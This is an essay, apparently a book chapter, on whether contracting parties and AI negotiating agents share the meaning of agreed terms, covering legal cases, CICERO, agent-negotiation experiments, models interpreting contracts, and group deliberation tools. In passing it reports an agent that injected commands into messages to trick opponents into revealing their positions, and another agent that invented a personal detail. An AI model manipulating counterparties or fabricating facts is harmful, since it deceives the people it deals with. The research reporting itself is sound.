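In the English case *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a seller had agreed to supply cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships named Peerless were sailing from Bombay to Liverpool, one in October and the other in December. The seller offered the cotton from the December ship, but the buyer refused it, saying that he had meant the October ship and the seller the December one. The court ruled in the buyer's favor. Lawyers usually explain the ruling by saying that the buyer and seller had never agreed on the same thing, so there was no contract to enforce.

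The *reference* requirement failed because the two men used interpretations, in the logician's sense, that differed in a single name. "The December cotton fulfils the contract" is true if "Peerless" stands for the December ship and false if it stands for the October one. *Composition* and *entailment* caused no trouble, because either man could work out from his own interpretation what the seller had to deliver and what the buyer owed. Each man's *intent* was also definite, at least by his own account.

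Asking both men to confirm the ship wouldn't have helped, because both would have answered "Peerless". To catch the misunderstanding, somebody would have had to know that there were two ships, or describe the ship by something other than its name, such as its sailing date. A better reader couldn't have saved the contract afterward either. Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling concerns how well a reader can recover the meaning a speaker intended, and here the two men meant different ships.

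Cotton prices had fallen sharply by the time the December ship arrived, so the buyer had a good reason to insist on the October ship. He may have been honest about which ship he had meant, but he might never have mentioned it if prices had risen. An engineer who asks a customer about a lift rarely has to worry that the customer stands to gain from how the words are interpreted.

### CICERO and the moves behind the messages

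In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once. In 2022, Meta's CICERO became the first AI system to play the full game, including the conversations, about as well as strong human players. Before each message, it went through roughly these steps:

1. A network predicted from the board and the conversations what each player was likely to do.
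2. A planner looked for moves that would do well against those predictions. It chose moves for CICERO and moves that the other player might plausibly make.
3. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote a message based on the chosen moves.
4. Filters discarded messages that made no sense or didn't fit the plan.

If CICERO were playing France, for example, the planner might choose to move its army from Marseilles to Spain and aim to have England send a fleet to the North Sea. The language model would write something like "I'm busy in Spain this year, so you can safely go north."

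CICERO played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

The language model didn't have to work out what "I'm busy in Spain" committed France to, because the planner had already chosen the move and the rules of the game determined its effect. The meaning came from a separate, complete model of a small world, much as Worden and Dalrymple want for specifications. The board has 75 named regions and no two share a name, so a mix-up over names like the one with the Peerless could hardly arise.

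The separate model kept messages in line with CICERO's current plan, but it didn't create a shared commitment. Promises in Diplomacy aren't binding, and CICERO could change its plan after sending a message. Its victories aren't good evidence of mutual understanding either. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games in 2024 and found that CICERO usually outplayed the human players but had limited ability to persuade and deceive. It seems to have won mainly through good tactics. CICERO's design is now dated, since a single general model can both plan and write, but it made the source of the meaning unusually easy to see.

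### Good deals and correct terms

Recent experiments mostly measure how good a deal an agent gets. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. The researchers scored the agents on how much value they claimed for themselves, how much they created for both sides, what impression they left, and how quickly they finished.

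Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but gained less from each. The agent that claimed the most value slipped commands into its messages to trick its opponents into revealing their positions. It needed no shared understanding to do this, and its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with. The overall winner prepared at length before bargaining and reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations.

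None of the four measures shows whether both agents understood the terms the same way. A landlord's agent and a tenant's agent could agree on "a quiet building" and both score well, even if one meant no parties and the other meant no piano. A direct test would ask each agent separately, after the deal, how the terms apply to specific cases and compare their answers.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied agents that bought and sold electronics, vehicles and houses for their users. Nine models played both roles. The buyer's agent had a budget, the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree on a price. The researchers found several kinds of costly error:

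- Buyers' agents exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B.
- Sellers' agents accepted prices below cost at rates from 0.31% to 7.91%.
- Some buyers' agents with generous budgets paid more than the list price, often after revealing the budget when the seller asked.
- Some kept bargaining until the rounds ran out, even after the seller had named a final price.

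These errors differ from the one over the Peerless. If an agent with a limit of $800 agrees to pay $850, both sides mean the same amount, but the agent has failed to do what its user wanted. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The study also shows how easily an experiment can record a deal without checking that both sides understand it the same way. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each of the buyer's replies as an acceptance or not. Suppose the buyer's agent writes "$900 works, with delivery included." If GPT-4o counts this as an acceptance, the experiment records a deal at $900, although the seller may have meant $900 without delivery. Such misunderstandings are unlikely when the price is the only term, but most real contracts have other terms too.

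### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude agents made deals that people then had to honor. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then traded on their behalf for a week. Each employee had a budget of $100, and the agents closed deals without checking with them first. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

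The exchange tested *reference* in a way that a simulation can't, because when an agent sold "19 ping pong balls", its owner had to bring them. The agents had to keep track of which object each deal concerned, but this was easy because the owners had described their own belongings and knew exactly what they had listed.

The trial also tested *intent*, with mixed results. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. His agent had guessed his tastes very well and had agreed with the seller's agent on the right object and a definite price, but he presumably didn't need a second one. Another agent, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. This invented detail did no harm, but in a sale, an agent that invented a recent repair could lead the buyer to agree to something the seller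 couldn't deliver.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same one for $38. On average, for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint. If people don't notice even a worse price, their satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent got subtler terms right.

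### Asking a model what the words mean

When parties disagree about a term, American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. In *Snell*, a recent insurance case, the parties disputed whether "landscaping" in a contractor's policy included installing a trampoline in the ground. Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word ordinarily means. He suggested that courts could use the models as one source among others, reasoning that they had learned from an enormous range of everyday text. He later asked them about "physically restrained" in a case about whether the phrase covers threatening people with a gun. *Judge AI* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one on the classic rule "no vehicles in the park".

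*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that this use of models assumes that there is one correct answer and that a model can supply it. The first assumption is doubtful in the trampoline case. The insurer may have thought of plants and the contractor of any work in a garden, or neither may have thought about trampolines. A court still has to decide, and it can use ordinary meaning as a public standard that doesn't depend on what either side had in mind. A model could help the court determine that meaning without recovering any shared intent, but its answer would have to be stable.

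Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this on 138 insurance disputes, wording the question nine ways for each. For example, they replaced "yes or no" with "no or yes", or asked whether the customer was *not* covered. They tested 15 models, and a model gave the same judgment under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs.

That figure makes the models look worse than they were. Most were small or old, and some had never been trained to answer questions. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 was fully consistent on only five of the 138 disputes, but it gave the same judgment under at least seven wordings on 125 of them. After the researchers adjusted the cutoff between "yes" and "no" to fit people's answers, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority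 view of ordinary readers 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

Newer models answer more consistently. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, gave ten models confidentiality agreements and asked whether each contract entailed a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. They asked each model 30 of these questions twelve times each. They kept the contract and the question the same, but varied which other questions appeared with it and which answers they asked for, and in what order.

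| Model | Right all 12 times | Same wrong answer all 12 times | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 2 | 9 |

GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the three models, but it also most often gave the same wrong answer every time, by the human annotators' standard. In a follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 29 of the 30 questions consistently when the request stayed the same, but only 23 when details unrelated to the contract changed. Most of its variation therefore came from those details.

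That is a problem when the parties have opposing interests. Each party can rephrase the question until the model gives the answer they want, a practice that Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". In the *Peerless* case, the buyer and the seller could each have brought to court a model's answer supporting their own reading of the contract.

### Recovering a term the parties wrote

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. One objection is that nobody can check a model's interpretation, because there is no accessible record of the right answer. In response, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) created such a record in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed on, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers then chose from four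 answers.

One contract was between a bottle maker and a tea company. The tea company told the bottle maker that it expected to need another 110,000 bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause made the tea company liable for bottles produced based on its forecasts. Many of the lawyers who got this wrong assumed that only a signed order would count, which is a sensible guess about such contracts in general.

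| Readers and what they saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Ordinary people, full contract with the clause hidden | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges, same contract | 59% |
| Six language models, same contract | 88% |
| Models, contract rewritten to favor the other side | 60% |
| Models, only the contract's title | 68% |

The models did 63 points better than guessing when they had the contract and 43 points better when they had only the title. About two-thirds of their advantage over guessing therefore came from knowing what such contracts usually contain, and the rest came from reading the text. The text still matters, because on one of the three contracts, an unusual deal with an artist, the models did almost no better than guessing when they couldn't read it.

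The researchers repeated the test with 119 contracts filed with the US financial regulator, mostly in 2026, and the models were right 87% of the time. They recovered about 94% of the clauses that followed the usual legal or commercial rule but only about 60% of those that reversed it. All six models missed the same five clauses, and another model classified each as reversing the usual rule. One of these clauses allowed a company to pass on its license to anyone without asking the owner. Consulting several models therefore protects against errors less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

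A party usually has to bargain for an unusual term, perhaps by accepting a lower price. If a court filled the gap with the model's best guess, that party could lose the term it had bargained for. Arbel and Hoffman propose treating models' predictions as evidence that the other side can challenge, rather than letting models decide cases. They also propose letting parties name a model in advance in a "Choice of Model" clause. Given the results of Zhang and colleagues, such a clause would also have to specify the wording of the question.

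The method measures whether a reader can recover what the parties wrote, but the parties may have understood those words differently. A model that restored a hidden "Peerless" in the cotton contract would get full marks, even though the buyer and seller meant different ships with that name.

### Wording that a group accepts

The more people read a sentence, the less likely they are to all read it the same way. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups who disagree about a public question. The participants first write their opinions. One model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. The participants criticize it, and the system revises it.

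More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the system took seconds rather than the minutes the mediators needed.

This is good evidence that a model can find wording that people endorse. It is weaker evidence of a shared meaning, because a vague statement can win such an election precisely by leaving the disputed point open. Suppose five residents discuss drones in a park and consider three statements:

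- A: The city should ban drones.
- B: The city should allow drones under 250 grams.
- C: The city should allow only reasonable use of drones.

Two residents rank the options A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and the fifth ranks C first. C beats both A and B by three votes to two. But C doesn't settle whether a child may fly a 200-gram drone on Sunday. The first two residents may read "reasonable use" as rescue work only, and the next two may think it includes the child's flight.

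C may be good enough for a joint letter to the council, and it may help people who disagree to keep talking. But a specification for the park's drone detector needs an answer about the child. After the vote, someone could ask each resident about cases like this to find out whether they share an answer or have agreed only on the wording.

*Towards Automating Deliberation*, by Palomo Hernández, examines the idea of democracy built into the system. The system's developers published a follow-up in 2026 on the tension between wide participation, good discussion and equal influence. Other researchers have launched Habermolt, a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Using agents adds another step at which meaning can get lost, because an agent must interpret its user's opinion before agreeing to anything, and the user may never read the discussion.

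### Bargaining over acceptable risk

ARIA's program for safe AI needs a more exact form of this kind of agreement, because its specifications contain numerical limits on risk and the people affected may want different limits. Ammann plans for groups with different interests to deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications. She also wants "quantitative bargaining solutions", mathematical rules for combining the groups' preferences, including when they are only partly known. ARIA has funded six teams to work on such social questions. Markus Brill's team at the University of Warwick studies how to aggregate preferences about safety, and Aviv Ovadya's team at the AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications that people reach by deliberation.

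The best-known bargaining rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. Under this rule, the parties work out what each would gain from each option compared with having no deal, and choose the option for which the product of their gains is largest. Suppose a grid operator and a hospital bargain over the highest acceptable yearly chance that an AI controller causes a blackout. The operator wants a loose limit because it is cheaper, and the hospital wants a strict one.

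| Limit | Operator's gain | Hospital's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The rule selects one in 1,000. But suppose the operator counts only power cuts that last over an hour, while the hospital counts every interruption. If the specification adopts the operator's definition, the limit no longer covers shorter cuts, and the hospital's gains might fall to 0, 1 and 4. The products are then 0, 6 and 8, so the same rule selects one in 10,000.

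The rule would have worked correctly both times, since it takes the stated gains as given, whatever the parties had in mind. A formal specification would at least require someone to define "blackout", and the hospital could then read the definition. A language model could help by asking both parties, before they state their gains, whether a ten-minute power cut counts as a blackout.
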